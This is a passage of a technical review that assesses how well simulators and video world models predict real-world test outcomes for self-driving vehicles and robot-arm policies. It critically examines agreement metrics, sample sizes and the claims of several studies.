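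### Newer comparisons

Recent experiments are better at locating the source of a disagreement between simulated and real results. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared four ways of testing a small car with a camera and lidar: full simulation, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed reality and fully real runs. It tested a modular driving system and an end-to-end one on indoor roads with real obstacles, and assessed actuation, perception and driving behaviour separately. The intermediate set-ups let a tester see whether a result changes when real motion replaces simulated motion, or only when real sensor data replace simulated data. Like the older experiments with scaled cars, it did not test the dynamics of a full-size vehicle.

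Comparisons with full-size vehicles now often start from a recorded drive. Luo and colleagues tested their statistical correction in a driving experiment where the simulator replayed two seconds of a real drive, then let the driving software control the simulated car for eight seconds. They compared the real and simulated drives on measures such as distance to the nearest road user at the end of those ten seconds. The short duration may help explain the high correlation they found, since small errors have little time to build up. The measures are continuous quantities from ordinary intersections, curves and stops, so the correlation doesn't show how often the real and simulated drives would receive different safety verdicts.

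*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports tests of six whole versions of the carmaker's driving software, both in a world model and in real vehicles. The versions ranked the same in both for two faults, hazardous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of −0.88 and −0.84. The correlations are presumably negative because a higher simulated score goes with fewer real faults.

This is useful evidence that simulation can rank versions, and it comes from real cars rather than a second simulator. But it covers only six versions, and by a standard approximation a correlation of 0.88 from so few points is compatible with a true value between about 0.24 and 0.99. Xiaomi also presents the two faults as examples, so they may not be typical.

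### Waabi's 99.7 percent

Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, has made the boldest claim about how closely simulation matches reality. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) reports that the company's simulator, Waabi World, has a realism score of 99.7 percent.

The method behind the number is a matched test:

1. A truck drives through a real situation, and Waabi records its path.
2. Engineers reconstruct the situation as a digital twin, including the other road users, the weather and the light.
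3. The twin supplies the opening of the simulated run. After that, the same release of the driving software controls the truck in a closed loop, typically for tens of seconds, and other road users can react to it.
4. Waabi compares the simulated path with the real one and calculates

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

Urtasun makes a good argument for comparing individual pairs instead of overall statistics. A simulated truck and a real truck might brake hard equally often, the simulated one because it detects pedestrians who aren't there and the real one because it mistakes pieces of tyre on a motorway for obstacles. Engineers who compared only the overall rates would look for the wrong fault. Using the same software release in both settings also avoids the main weakness of the scaled-car experiment.

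The score itself is much harder to interpret. Urtasun doesn't explain what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance travelled, an error of 0.3 percent is 1.7 metres for a truck that drives at 100 km/h for 20 seconds and covers 556 metres. An error of that size would often be harmless along the road, but sideways it would put the truck partly in the next lane.

The average can also hide the cases a safety tester cares about. Suppose 999 scenarios score 99.8 percent and one scores 50 percent because the simulated truck stops for a pedestrian whom the real truck doesn't detect. The average is still 99.75 percent.

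Waabi doesn't report the number of pairs, how it chose them, the spread of the scores, or the rates of false confidence and false alarm. The five examples it shows are lane changes and merges that ended safely, with scores from 99.0 to 99.8 percent. Waabi also gives no score for a crude simulator on the same drives. Even a crude simulator might score well on a straight road with little traffic, because the truck mostly keeps going.

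The result is reasonable evidence that Waabi World closely reproduces the paths of some ordinary drives, but it doesn't show in what share of dangerous situations the simulated truck would pass and the real one would crash. Urtasun goes further and calls it "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator faithfully replicates real driving. Urtasun also wants every developer to publish a realism score. These scores would be far more useful with a table showing whether the truck passed or failed each test in simulation and in reality.

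### The same verdict for the same reason

Two unrelated failures can be counted as a match even in a complete table of verdicts. In the GoMentum experiment, one case failed in simulation and in two track runs. In the first run, Apollo did not detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. In the second, Apollo detected the dummy but kept switching between giving way and going first. Both runs count as confirming the simulated failure, although they point to different faults. Fixing the object detector might have prevented only the first failure.

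Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, propose a test for this problem. They argue that software should produce the same output for a real scene and its simulated copy, and rely on the same evidence in both. For example, a network might choose the same steering angle for both images, but use the lane markings in the real one and a strange pattern in the sky in the simulated one. Its outputs could then easily differ in the next scene.

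To find what a network relies on, the method looks for the smallest change to an image x that would noticeably alter the output. It searches for a changed image x′ that minimises

(s(x′) − s*)² + w · mean|x′ − x| + λ · TV(x′).

Here s is the network's output, such as a steering angle, and s* is a target slightly different from the original output. The second term keeps the changes small, and the third discourages scattered changes. The weights w and λ balance the three terms. The pixels that had to change most form a map of the decisive parts of the image. The method makes one map for the real image and one for the simulated image, divides both into a coarse grid, and takes the average squared difference between them. A low value means the network relied on similar parts of both images. A second version groups the pixels by what they show, such as road, sky or buildings, so an engineer can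 see which of these the network relied on differently in the two images.

Safaei and colleagues tested this on matched pairs of real and synthetic street images, using ten image generators and three networks. One network predicted steering, one marked the drivable area and one marked lane lines. Synthetic images that looked more realistic, or produced outputs closer to those from the real images, did not consistently lead to more similar maps.

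This could mean that the maps contain information that the usual measures miss, or that the maps are noisy. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers built a test case in which they knew the network relied on a particular cue. Their method detected the cue, while a comparison of outputs missed it. This supports the first explanation, but only for a case built for the purpose. Using the maps to improve the image generators gave no advantage on this benchmark.

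Safaei and colleagues describe the method as a diagnostic, not a safety certificate. They tested single images, with no car driving, so they have not shown that a mismatch between maps predicts a different test result on the road. The scores also depend on the search settings and can't be compared between networks.

A simulated test and a real one can have the same outcome even when the simulator's physics is wrong, as a small experiment with a real car shows. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026) tested software that performs a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins through 180 degrees and continues forwards. They ran 1,152 trials in the CARLA simulator with different weather, starting conditions and control settings. Only 16.9 percent were acceptable, compared with a reported success rate of about 90 percent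 under the conditions used for development. They used these results to choose a low speed at which a real attempt should be safe, then performed two J-turns with a Mini Cooper in an open car park.

| | Accepted simulated runs (average) | Real run 1 | Real run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of direction | 181.6° | 179.3° | 170.7° |
| Peak sideways acceleration (m/s²) | 17.0 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Peak body roll | 0.25° | 2.6° | 1.9° |

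Both real turns were within the permitted 10 degrees of a half-turn, so a tester who recorded only completed turns would have counted two matches. But the simulated car's sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real car's, and its roll was only about a tenth as large. The simulated runs were faster, which explains some of the extra acceleration but not the smaller roll, because a car that corners harder should lean more. Chandra Shekar and colleagues conclude that the simulated suspension is probably too stiff and transfers the car's weight incorrectly.

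The researchers say that neither the simulated data nor the real data alone would have revealed the defect. That is slightly too strong, since an engineer could have noticed that 17 m/s² is more than ordinary tyres can deliver on asphalt. But the simulated roll of a quarter of a degree doesn't look obviously wrong until it is compared with the real car's two degrees, and that comparison pointed to the suspension. An error in the simulated suspension might not matter in a slow J-turn but could change the outcome when a loaded van swerves at speed. The two real runs could not test that, because the researchers had chosen settings in which the simulator predicted a safe turn.

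## Robot policies compared in physics simulators and on real arms

Matched tests are much faster with a robot arm than with a car. A researcher can reset the cup, restart the arm and get another result within minutes, whereas the pedestrian tests at GoMentum took a full day. For *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 800 pairs of simulated and real rollouts in a laboratory. Robotics therefore has some of the best evidence on whether a simulator can support a ranking claim.

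The physics is harder to simulate for robot arms than for cars, however, because an arm does most of its work by touching things, while a car should touch only the road. Suppose a gripper presses on each side of a full drink can with a force of 4 newtons, and the can weighs 3.5 newtons. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5, friction can support 2 × 0.5 × 4 = 4 newtons, and the gripper can lift the can. At 0.4, friction can support only 3.2 newtons, and the can slips. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) used friction values typical of each material and typical densities found with a search engine or GPT-4. When the mass of a can and the friction of the gripper were varied, success rates changed by up to 15 percent, but the ranking of the policies stayed much the same.

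Soft objects are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe a rigid cup's position and orientation, but a towel can bend anywhere, so a simulator has to track many points on it, and every fold creates new contacts. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists soft objects and complex contact among the things current simulators still handle badly. Most of the comparisons below therefore use rigid objects and simple hinged or sliding ones, such as drawers.

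### Three measures of agreement

Researchers usually run several policies both in simulation and on a real robot, then measure how well the two sets of success rates agree. Let Rᵢ be the real success rate of policy i, Sᵢ its simulated success rate, and N the number of policies.

- *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when real scores are plotted against simulated ones: r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²], where R̄ and S̄ are the averages. It is 1 for a perfect rising line and about 0 when there is no linear relationship.
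- *Spearman rank correlation* uses only the order. If dᵢ is the difference between a policy's real and simulated rank, and there are no ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ²/[N(N² − 1)]. It is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse.
- *Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which Li and colleagues introduced, measures how costly the ranking mistakes are. For each policy, take all the others that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, and find the largest real difference in success rate among those pairs. MMRV is the average of these values over all policies, so 0 is best.

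Suppose three policies really succeed in 80, 50 and 40 percent of attempts, and two simulators each get one pair in the wrong order:

| | Real | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Policy B | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Policy C | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| Spearman correlation | | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MMRV | | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Simulator X swaps B and C, whose real success rates differ by 10 points. The largest violation is 0 for A and 0.10 for both B and C, so the MMRV is 0.20/3, or about 0.07. Simulator Y swaps A and B, which differ by 30 points. A developer who trusted Y would choose a policy that succeeds 50 percent of the time over one that succeeds 80 percent of the time. Both mistakes give the same Spearman correlation. The Pearson correlation distinguishes them here, but a little noise can change it a lot when all the policies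 are about equally good.

None of these measures detects a constant error. *DREAM* (2026) describes a reconstructed scene that ranked three policies correctly on two tasks, with an MMRV of 0 and Pearson correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. But nearly all the simulated success rates were 7 to 14 percentage points lower than the real ones.

### Robots that slid along walls

An early experiment showed how a single flaw in a simulator can ruin its ranking of robot policies. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) tested nine navigation policies in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, and on LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot. The robot had to reach a given point in a room with cardboard obstacles. The researchers scanned the room in three layouts and ran the same routes in the simulator and the real room. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated ones took less than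 a minute.

With the settings of a 2019 competition, all but one of the policies succeeded in nearly every simulated run, while their real success rates varied widely. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. One cause was that Habitat let a robot slide along a wall after hitting it, as video games often do. Through trial and error in simulation, some policies had learned to push into walls and cut corners. Habitat also measured each move as a straight line from start to finish, so a slide round a corner could count as a shortcut through the wall. The real robot has bump sensors and stops when it touches something.

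Kadian and colleagues then tested the simulator with sliding on and off at each of 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. Simulated and real results agreed best with sliding off and no random error. The correlation for success rose from 0.18 to 0.844, and the correlation for a score that also rewards short paths rose from 0.603 to 0.875. On the second score, the number of pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36.

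The improved figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the settings that best fitted these nine policies in this one room. Oddly, those settings made the simulated robot move perfectly, which no real robot does, and the researchers suspect that their model of movement errors didn't match the real conditions. The main finding is still convincing because it has a clear mechanism. Sliding helps a policy that has learned to exploit it much more than one that avoids walls, so it distorts comparisons between them. Later navigation work, such as *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), switched sliding off for this reason.

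### SIMPLER and policies trained on real arms

Many robot policies are now trained on recordings of real arms, so they can't have learned a simulator's quirks, but simulated images can differ from those they were trained on. Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated test scenes for two common robots, to find out whether such policies could still be ranked in simulation. The scenes were not meant to be exact digital twins. Li and colleagues replayed recorded commands on the simulated arm and adjusted the stiffness and damping of its joints until it followed the recorded path. They also placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied the objects' surfaces from photographs.

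On three tasks with one of the robots, the simulated and real results of six policies had an average Pearson correlation of 0.924 and an MMRV of 0.056. Ranking the same policies by how closely they predicted the actions in recorded demonstrations, much like an open-loop test of driving software, did worse, with a correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375. But the six policies were easy to rank, because three were the same model at the beginning of its training, 15 percent of the way through and at the end.

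A smaller experiment in the same work is more persuasive because the simulation predicted a weakness that nobody had yet looked for on the real robot. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base never succeeded with the arm's original colours but succeeded in 29.3 percent of attempts with one set of corrected colours. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive to the colours. When the researchers then covered the real arm in gift wrap, Octo-Base's performance again fell more than RT-1-X's.

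SIMPLER's photographed backgrounds work only with a fixed camera, but many newer policies also use a wrist camera. According to Jain and colleagues, SIMPLER's results no longer closely match real-world results for recent policies.

### Five policies in three simulators

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) tested SIMPLER and two newer simulators, REALM and *VLA-Arena*. REALM simulates DROID, a widely used research set-up with a seven-jointed arm. Sedlacek and colleagues had tuned the friction and inertia of REALM's simulated joints to match recorded movements. *VLA-Arena* is a benchmark of 170 tasks at three levels of difficulty, designed to find the limits of what policies can do.

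All the policies were vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Three belong to the π₀ family and two to NVIDIA's GR00T series. The researchers set up nine tabletop tasks, including picking up objects, rotating them and opening things, in the simulators and on a real DROID arm. They tested each policy under four kinds of change: altered images (blur, contrast or lighting), moved objects, reworded instructions and unfamiliar objects. They ran 20 simulated rollouts and 5 real ones for each combination of policy, task and change. The whole study used 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real rollouts.

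The table gives the Spearman correlation between the simulated and real order of the five policies, with the average MMRV in the last column:

| | Altered images | Moved objects | Reworded instructions | Unfamiliar objects | Average | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | not tested | 0.400 | 0.128 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.030 |

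The researchers also asked whether the same changes cause trouble in simulation and in reality. For each policy, they gave the change with the highest success rate a value of 0 and the one with the lowest a value of 1, and placed the others in between. These are the averages over the five policies:

| | Altered images | Moved objects | Reworded instructions | Unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
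| Real arm | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | not tested |

Unfamiliar objects lowered policies' scores the most on the real arm and in REALM, while moved objects lowered them the most in VLA-Arena. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena might therefore work on the wrong weakness. The simulators that ranked policies better also reproduced the real arm's pattern of failures better, which makes sense because a policy's score depends on how it copes with each difficulty. With only three simulators, though, their order on these two measures would match by chance one time in six.

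The researchers also tested whether differences between the simulators' objects could explain the results. They replaced the banana in one REALM task with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber, after a little extra training on each. Success rates changed, but the ranking of the policies did not. They conclude that the realism of the simulator matters more than the exact object, but one task and six objects of roughly the same shape are limited evidence for this.

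### How much five policies can show

Five real rollouts on each of nine tasks give 45 results per policy and condition. If a policy succeeds about half the time, the standard error is √(0.25/45), or about 7 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between two policies is about 10. If one policy is truly 5 points better than another, the real test will rank them in the wrong order almost a third of the time. Part of the disagreement with the simulators may therefore come from noise in the real results. REALM's average MMRV of 0.03, or 3 points, is well within that noise.

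The small number of policies is a more serious limit. With only five, swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking lowers the Spearman correlation by 0.1, and a random ranking would reach 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time. Averaging over four conditions helps, but less than four separate experiments would, because the same five policies were tested in each condition.

REALM's lead over VLA-Arena comes entirely from the altered images, without which VLA-Arena would average 0.77 and REALM 0.73. VLA-Arena probably did fail on the altered images, since its MMRV was 0.188 and it must have misordered policies that differed widely on the real arm. But both simulators ranked π₀.₅ first in all four conditions, and it was first on the real arm in three, so a developer who only wanted to pick the best policy would have done equally well with either.

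The comparison also changed REALM's layout test, which originally moves only the surrounding objects, so that it moves the object the robot has to handle. SIMPLER lacked two of the nine tasks as well as the unfamiliar objects. The researchers warn against treating the results as a definitive ranking of simulators. The study does support the claim that a simulator can help show which policy is better, and that how much it helps can vary greatly from one kind of change to another. The scores measure only whether the robot completed its task, so they are no evidence about how often it would hurt someone.

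### Fine-tuning a policy for the simulator

Fine-tuning the policies on demonstrations recorded in REALM raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.700 to 0.875 and lowered the MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015. The pattern of failures also moved closer to the real one. Some policies became worse at some tasks, but the purpose was to make the scores more informative, which did not require higher scores.

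Fine-tuning on five demonstrations per task improved several of the measures, and ten gave the best overall agreement with the real results. With 20, the ranking of the policies was still reasonably accurate, but the pattern of failures matched reality less closely than with no fine-tuning. The researchers think the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks, so changes such as a reworded instruction no longer affected them much. They identified ten as the best number by comparing with the real results, so a developer without such results wouldn't know where to stop.

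Jain and colleagues found the same rise and fall with a different simulator, PolaRiS, which uses Gaussian splatting to turn a short video of a real room into a simulated scene. Without fine-tuning, the simulated scores agreed too poorly with the real ones to rank policies accurately. After brief training on about 350 simulated demonstrations, the Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 over six scenes, and longer training lowered it. When the researchers combined real arm movements with simulated images, the results suggested that the images were the main source of error. An untuned policy may fail in simulation only because a shadow is missing, a false alarm that a little training can prevent.

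Fine-tuning a policy on simulated demonstrations changes its weights. If a developer fine-tunes a copy for the simulator and deploys the original, the policy tested in simulation is not the one that will move the real arm. Suppose the original often ignores the word "left" in an instruction, and the simulated demonstrations happen to correct this. The copy will pass the test even though the original will still reach for the wrong cup. This mismatch may have little effect on a ranking if fine-tuning affects every policy in much the same way, but a policy that learns unusually fast from a few demonstrations would get an unfair advantage. Testing a fine-tuned copy is much harder to defend when the goal is to estimate how often one particular release fails.

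Jain and colleagues reduce the risk by taking all their demonstrations from scenes and tasks that don't appear in the test, so the policy can adapt to simulated images without training on the test tasks. *X2Real* (2026), from the company X Square Robot, also keeps training and test scenes separate. Its best policy succeeded in 53.9 percent of attempts under familiar conditions and 34.3 percent under unfamiliar ones, which suggests how much training in the test setting can inflate a policy's score. The company also reports a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real scores for a model trained only on real data. That avoids the problem of altered weights, but if the correlation compares one model's scores on different tasks, it measures how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard, not which policy is better.

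In *H2RBench*, Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) train one policy for the simulator and a separate one for the real arm, so their test compares training methods, not finished policies. The Pearson correlation of 0.89 between their simulated and real results covers 16 combinations of four methods and four tasks. Some of that agreement probably comes from differences in task difficulty, because putting a mug on a plate is easier than fitting a ring over a peg whichever method is used.

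A developer could check whether fine-tuning has changed a policy in ways that matter by running both versions on the real arm. If each succeeds about half the time, measuring the difference to within 5 percentage points would take about 770 independent rollouts per version, or more than 1,500 for a single policy. The June comparison used 1,115 for all five policies.

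## Video world models as test environments for robots

A physics simulator can test a robot only in scenes that somebody has modelled, down to the friction of the gripper's fingers. A video world model, which generates the next camera images from earlier ones and the robot's actions, can start from a photograph. To add scissors to the scene, the tester edits the photograph. Nobody has to specify how heavy the scissors are or how easily they slide, but the model has to get both roughly right from its training on video.

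### Google DeepMind's Veo evaluation

In December 2025 Google DeepMind published *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), one of the more thorough comparisons of generated and real robot tests. The team took Veo 2, a model that makes videos from written descriptions, and trained it further on recordings of robots at work. The adapted model takes an image of the scene and the robot's planned sequence of poses, and generates video of what follows. The robot, ALOHA 2, has two arms and four cameras: one overhead, one at the side and one on each wrist. The team tiled the four views into one picture so that the model generates them together. Otherwise, a block could be in the gripper in one view and on the table in another.

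A test runs as a closed loop. The policy receives the latest generated images and the instruction, and plans about a second of movement. Veo generates the images that this movement should produce, and the policy plans again from those. The test ends after eight seconds, and a person marks the video as a success or a failure.

The team tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They varied the objects, the backdrop and the wording of the instruction, which sometimes contained spelling mistakes or was in another language. This gave 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They ran more than 1,600 real trials for comparison, covering these combinations and a further set of altered scenes. Veo ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones.

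However, the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. Choromanski and colleagues list contact with small objects among the model's weaknesses. If a grape vanished between the gripper's fingers in the generated video, the test would record a failure where the real robot would have succeeded. A developer could reasonably use Veo to decide which version to try first on a real arm, but would need real trials to correct the predicted success rates.

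For the altered scenes, an image-editing model changed the overhead photograph, and a second adapted version of Veo generated the other three views to match. The edits added a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. The team then built the same scenes with real items and ran five of the policies in them.

For the policy that did best in ordinary scenes, Veo correctly predicted that the toys would affect success least and the unfamiliar objects most. The Pearson correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, and the MMRV was 0.06. If the correlation covers only the four kinds of change, it is weak evidence on its own, because four pairs of unrelated numbers would correlate at 0.86 or more about 7 percent of the time. Predicted and real success rates also agreed well across the five policies when the background or the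 toys changed, which supports the result. With unfamiliar objects, all five policies mostly failed, so there was little difference between them to predict.

The videos also helped explain the failures. When the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, the best policy reached for a banana instead. A world model is well suited to finding this kind of mistake because the robot makes it before touching anything.

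### The search for unsafe behaviour

The team used the same system to look for dangerous behaviour that would be hard to provoke safely in a laboratory. They generated table scenes, each paired with a request, and filtered the pairs with the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each scene had to contain a hazard, such as a knife or a hot object, and the problem had to be recognisable only from the image and the request together. The situation also had to be ambiguous, as when a user asks for "the bottle" and one of several bottles is unsafe to handle. The team left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device, because a filter can reject those without running the policy.

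Choromanski and colleagues describe two of the results. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot moved its gripper towards the block and touched a human hand. When told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The team set up both scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour. A failure that recurs on the real robot is good evidence of a fault, even if the simulator is inaccurate.

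Choromanski and colleagues don't report how many false alarms or misses there were, how many scenes they generated, how many videos showed unsafe behaviour, or how many of those they tried to reproduce. Without these numbers, nobody can tell what share of the policy's dangerous behaviour the search finds.

Suppose a search flags 30 of 1,000 scenes as dangerous, and 24 of them prove dangerous when rebuilt with real props. Only one alarm in five was false. But if 5 percent of the other 970 scenes are also dangerous, the search missed about 48 and found only a third of the dangerous scenes. To discover this, the team would also have to build a random sample of the unflagged scenes. Even if it built 60 and saw no incident, 5 percent of the unflagged scenes could still be dangerous.

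Tests in a video model are likely to miss some unsafe behavior. A generated video contains no measurement of force, so a gripper that brushes a finger may look much like one that crushes it. Google also filtered unsafe content out of Veo's original training videos. If this removed footage of accidents, the model had fewer examples of them to learn from.

### Closed-loop runs and replayed actions

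Later papers report closer agreement with real robots, but they don't all test the same thing. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye et al., 2026) compares its world model with RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real tests with the DROID arm. Eight policies started from the opening camera images of real RoboArena tests and continued inside the model, where they saw only generated images. Over 4,186 runs of 30 seconds each, the policies' scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 with the leaderboard and a Spearman correlation of 0.970. The whole experiment took 100 GPU-hours.

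Errors can build up over 30 seconds of video. One remedy is to train the network on its own output, but in the researchers' small-scale tests this produced convincing videos that followed the robot's actions less closely. They therefore trained their network on a mixture of noisy real frames and frames it had partly generated. Removing the real frames harmed the video more than removing the generated ones.

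Jeon and colleagues also edited the opening images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and a nuclear facility. The scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard, and they take this as a sign that the method could test policies before deployment in such places. However, the leaderboard contains no tests from a mine or a spacecraft, so the correlation shows only that the new backgrounds hardly changed the policies' ranking in the world model. The policies might well rank differently in a real mine.

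In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six RoboArena policies. The predictions of their model, HF-WM, were off by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the MMRV was 0.002. The only ranking error was a predicted tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success. The comparison covered 90 matched sessions per policy, 540 in all.

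For each session, HF-WM received only the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, and generated the video that should result. The experiment therefore replayed actions, and the policies could not react to the generated images. Veo and RoboWorld ran closed-loop tests, in which the policy chooses its actions from the generated images, so a cup that drifts two centimetres in an image can lead the arm to the wrong place.

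The matched sessions imply that the actions came from the real runs. If so, the task was also easier because a robot that misses a cup often goes back and tries again, so its recorded movements contain a clue that the first attempt failed. A developer would then also have to run the policy on a real robot before HF-WM could predict how well it did there.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GigaWorld-1*, ran policies in a closed loop and compared the outcomes with those on real robots. They describe an analysis of 324,000 generated rollouts, but these are short segments. A complete run takes about 20 to 30 of them, so the total is roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete runs. On four tasks, including folding paper boxes and pouring fries into a box, three models from a public competition often overestimated success rates. GigaWorld-1's predictions were closer to the real rates.

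The team's headline improvement of 14.9 percent is GigaWorld-1's gain over the best general-purpose video model on an average of six automatic measures, one of which rates how attractive the images look.

| | Did the policy react to generated images? | Who judged success? | Main comparison with real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo | Yes | People | Eight policies ranked accurately, success rates too low |
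| RoboWorld | Yes | GPT-4o | Correlation of 0.989 over eight policies |
| HF-WM | No, the model replayed actions | GPT-5 | Correlation of 0.983 over six policies |
| GigaWorld-1 | Yes | People and an AI model | Success rates closer to reality than those of three rivals |

The small difference between RoboWorld's correlation (0.989, from eight policies) and HF-WM's (0.983, from six) is not statistically meaningful. Their approximate 95% confidence intervals are 0.94 to 0.998 and 0.85 to 0.998, respectively.

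### Invented objects and invented successes

The errors in these videos are often physically implausible. In one Veo example, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists objects that pass through each other, jump to another place or disappear. In RoboWorld, the scene is usually stable until the robot touches an object, which may then fall apart or change shape.

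Contact is difficult to predict because the images leave out much of what determines the result. A full drink can and an empty one look the same, so a video model's prediction of whether the can will slip is a guess that may change from one run to the next. RoboWorld also calculates the arm's position from the policy's commands alone, so if the gripper pushes against a table, the calculated position keeps changing as though nothing were in the way.

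A video model can also show a robot completing a task that it would really have failed. These invented successes are harder to notice than invented objects because the video can look perfect. In an example from *MiraBench* (2026), the model is given a description in which a humanoid robot tries to lift a milk carton and fails, but it generates a video of the robot lifting the carton cleanly. This probably happens because the training data consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so the model tends to generate a carton that rises when a hand closes round it.

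The written instruction can make this worse. Tu and colleagues found that text made their model follow the robot's actions less accurately, because the video could follow the meaning of the words instead, so they used the same neutral sentence for every robot task. RoboWorld's video model receives no text, so it can't infer the intended outcome from the instruction.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a video model from generating false successes, without collecting new failures on real robots. They shifted the end point of recorded arm movements so that the gripper might miss, and had the model generate video of the result. No real video of these altered movements existed, but some errors are obvious without one, such as a bottle that rises although the gripper has missed it. They used human labels to train another AI model to recognise such errors, and used its scores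 to train the video model further.

After extra training against an AI judge, the share of videos with an implausible interaction fell from 48 to 6 percent in 160 tests with altered movements. Such training can teach a model to satisfy the judge, so three people counted the remaining defects without knowing which model had made each video. A standard video quality score did not reveal the problem, since it was 72.8 before the training and 72.5 after.

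The team also counted invented successes directly. They ran four policies in RoboTwin 2.0, a conventional physics simulator, and replayed the resulting 240 sequences of actions in DreamTrue and in an earlier world model, Ctrl-World. People then judged whether each generated video showed a success:

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Failures shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |
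| Error in the overall success rate | +5.4 points | +0.4 points |
| Runs with the wrong outcome | 16% | 10% |

DreamTrue's overall success rate is almost exactly right because its false successes and false failures cancel out. It still gets the outcome of one run in ten wrong, and 12 of the 97 successes it shows were failures in RoboTwin. HF-WM's average error of 2.4 points could hide individual errors in the same way. Tu and colleagues mark individual disagreements for two tasks but do not report the total number of false successes and false failures over the 540 sessions.

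This is the clearest count of false confidence for any of these systems, but it uses RoboTwin as the ground truth, so any mistake DreamTrue shares with RoboTwin would count as correct. DreamTrue had also trained on other RoboTwin recordings, which may make RoboTwin easier for it to imitate than a real kitchen.

A model that always predicts failure never predicts a false success, so reducing the number of predicted successes is not enough by itself. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) reports a similar case, in which researchers labelled every altered action in the training data as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. The model became less biased toward success, but it also rated successful actions much lower and distinguished them less well from failing ones. Testers therefore need to know both how many failures a model rates as successes at a fixed threshold and how well it separates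 failures from successes.

A world model that gets a policy's success rate right can still misrepresent how the policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with two conventional simulators and a real humanoid robot. It sorted failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. In the RoboTwin tests, the models' error in how often each type occurred averaged 16 to 34 percentage points. All seven, including the one that best tracked the policies' success rates, also did poorly at reproducing differences in the stage at which policies failed.

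The researchers then looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket, that made a policy much less successful. In 95 percent of these comparisons in RoboTwin, the world models understated the drop in success. Some understatement was expected, because the researchers had selected changes with a large effect, and any imperfect model will tend to underestimate those. But safety testers need to find such changes. If a robot drops a knife only when the basket is ten centimetres further away, a model that underestimates the effect of distance could make both positions look safe.

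A policy trained inside a world model can also learn to exploit these errors. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* points out that the policy may find movements that succeed only because of a fault in the model, much as navigation robots learned to slide along Habitat's walls. If the developer then tests the policy in the same model, the test will count those movements as successes.

### When another AI model judges the video

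People judged Veo's runs, but watching tens of thousands of videos is impractical, so newer systems use an AI model as the judge. In RoboWorld, GPT-4o receives one frame per second and gives a score from 0 to 5, with 5 for a completed task and 4 for a near success. If the video breaks down just as the robot touches the object, the policy gets 3, so that it doesn't lose all credit for an error in the world model's video.

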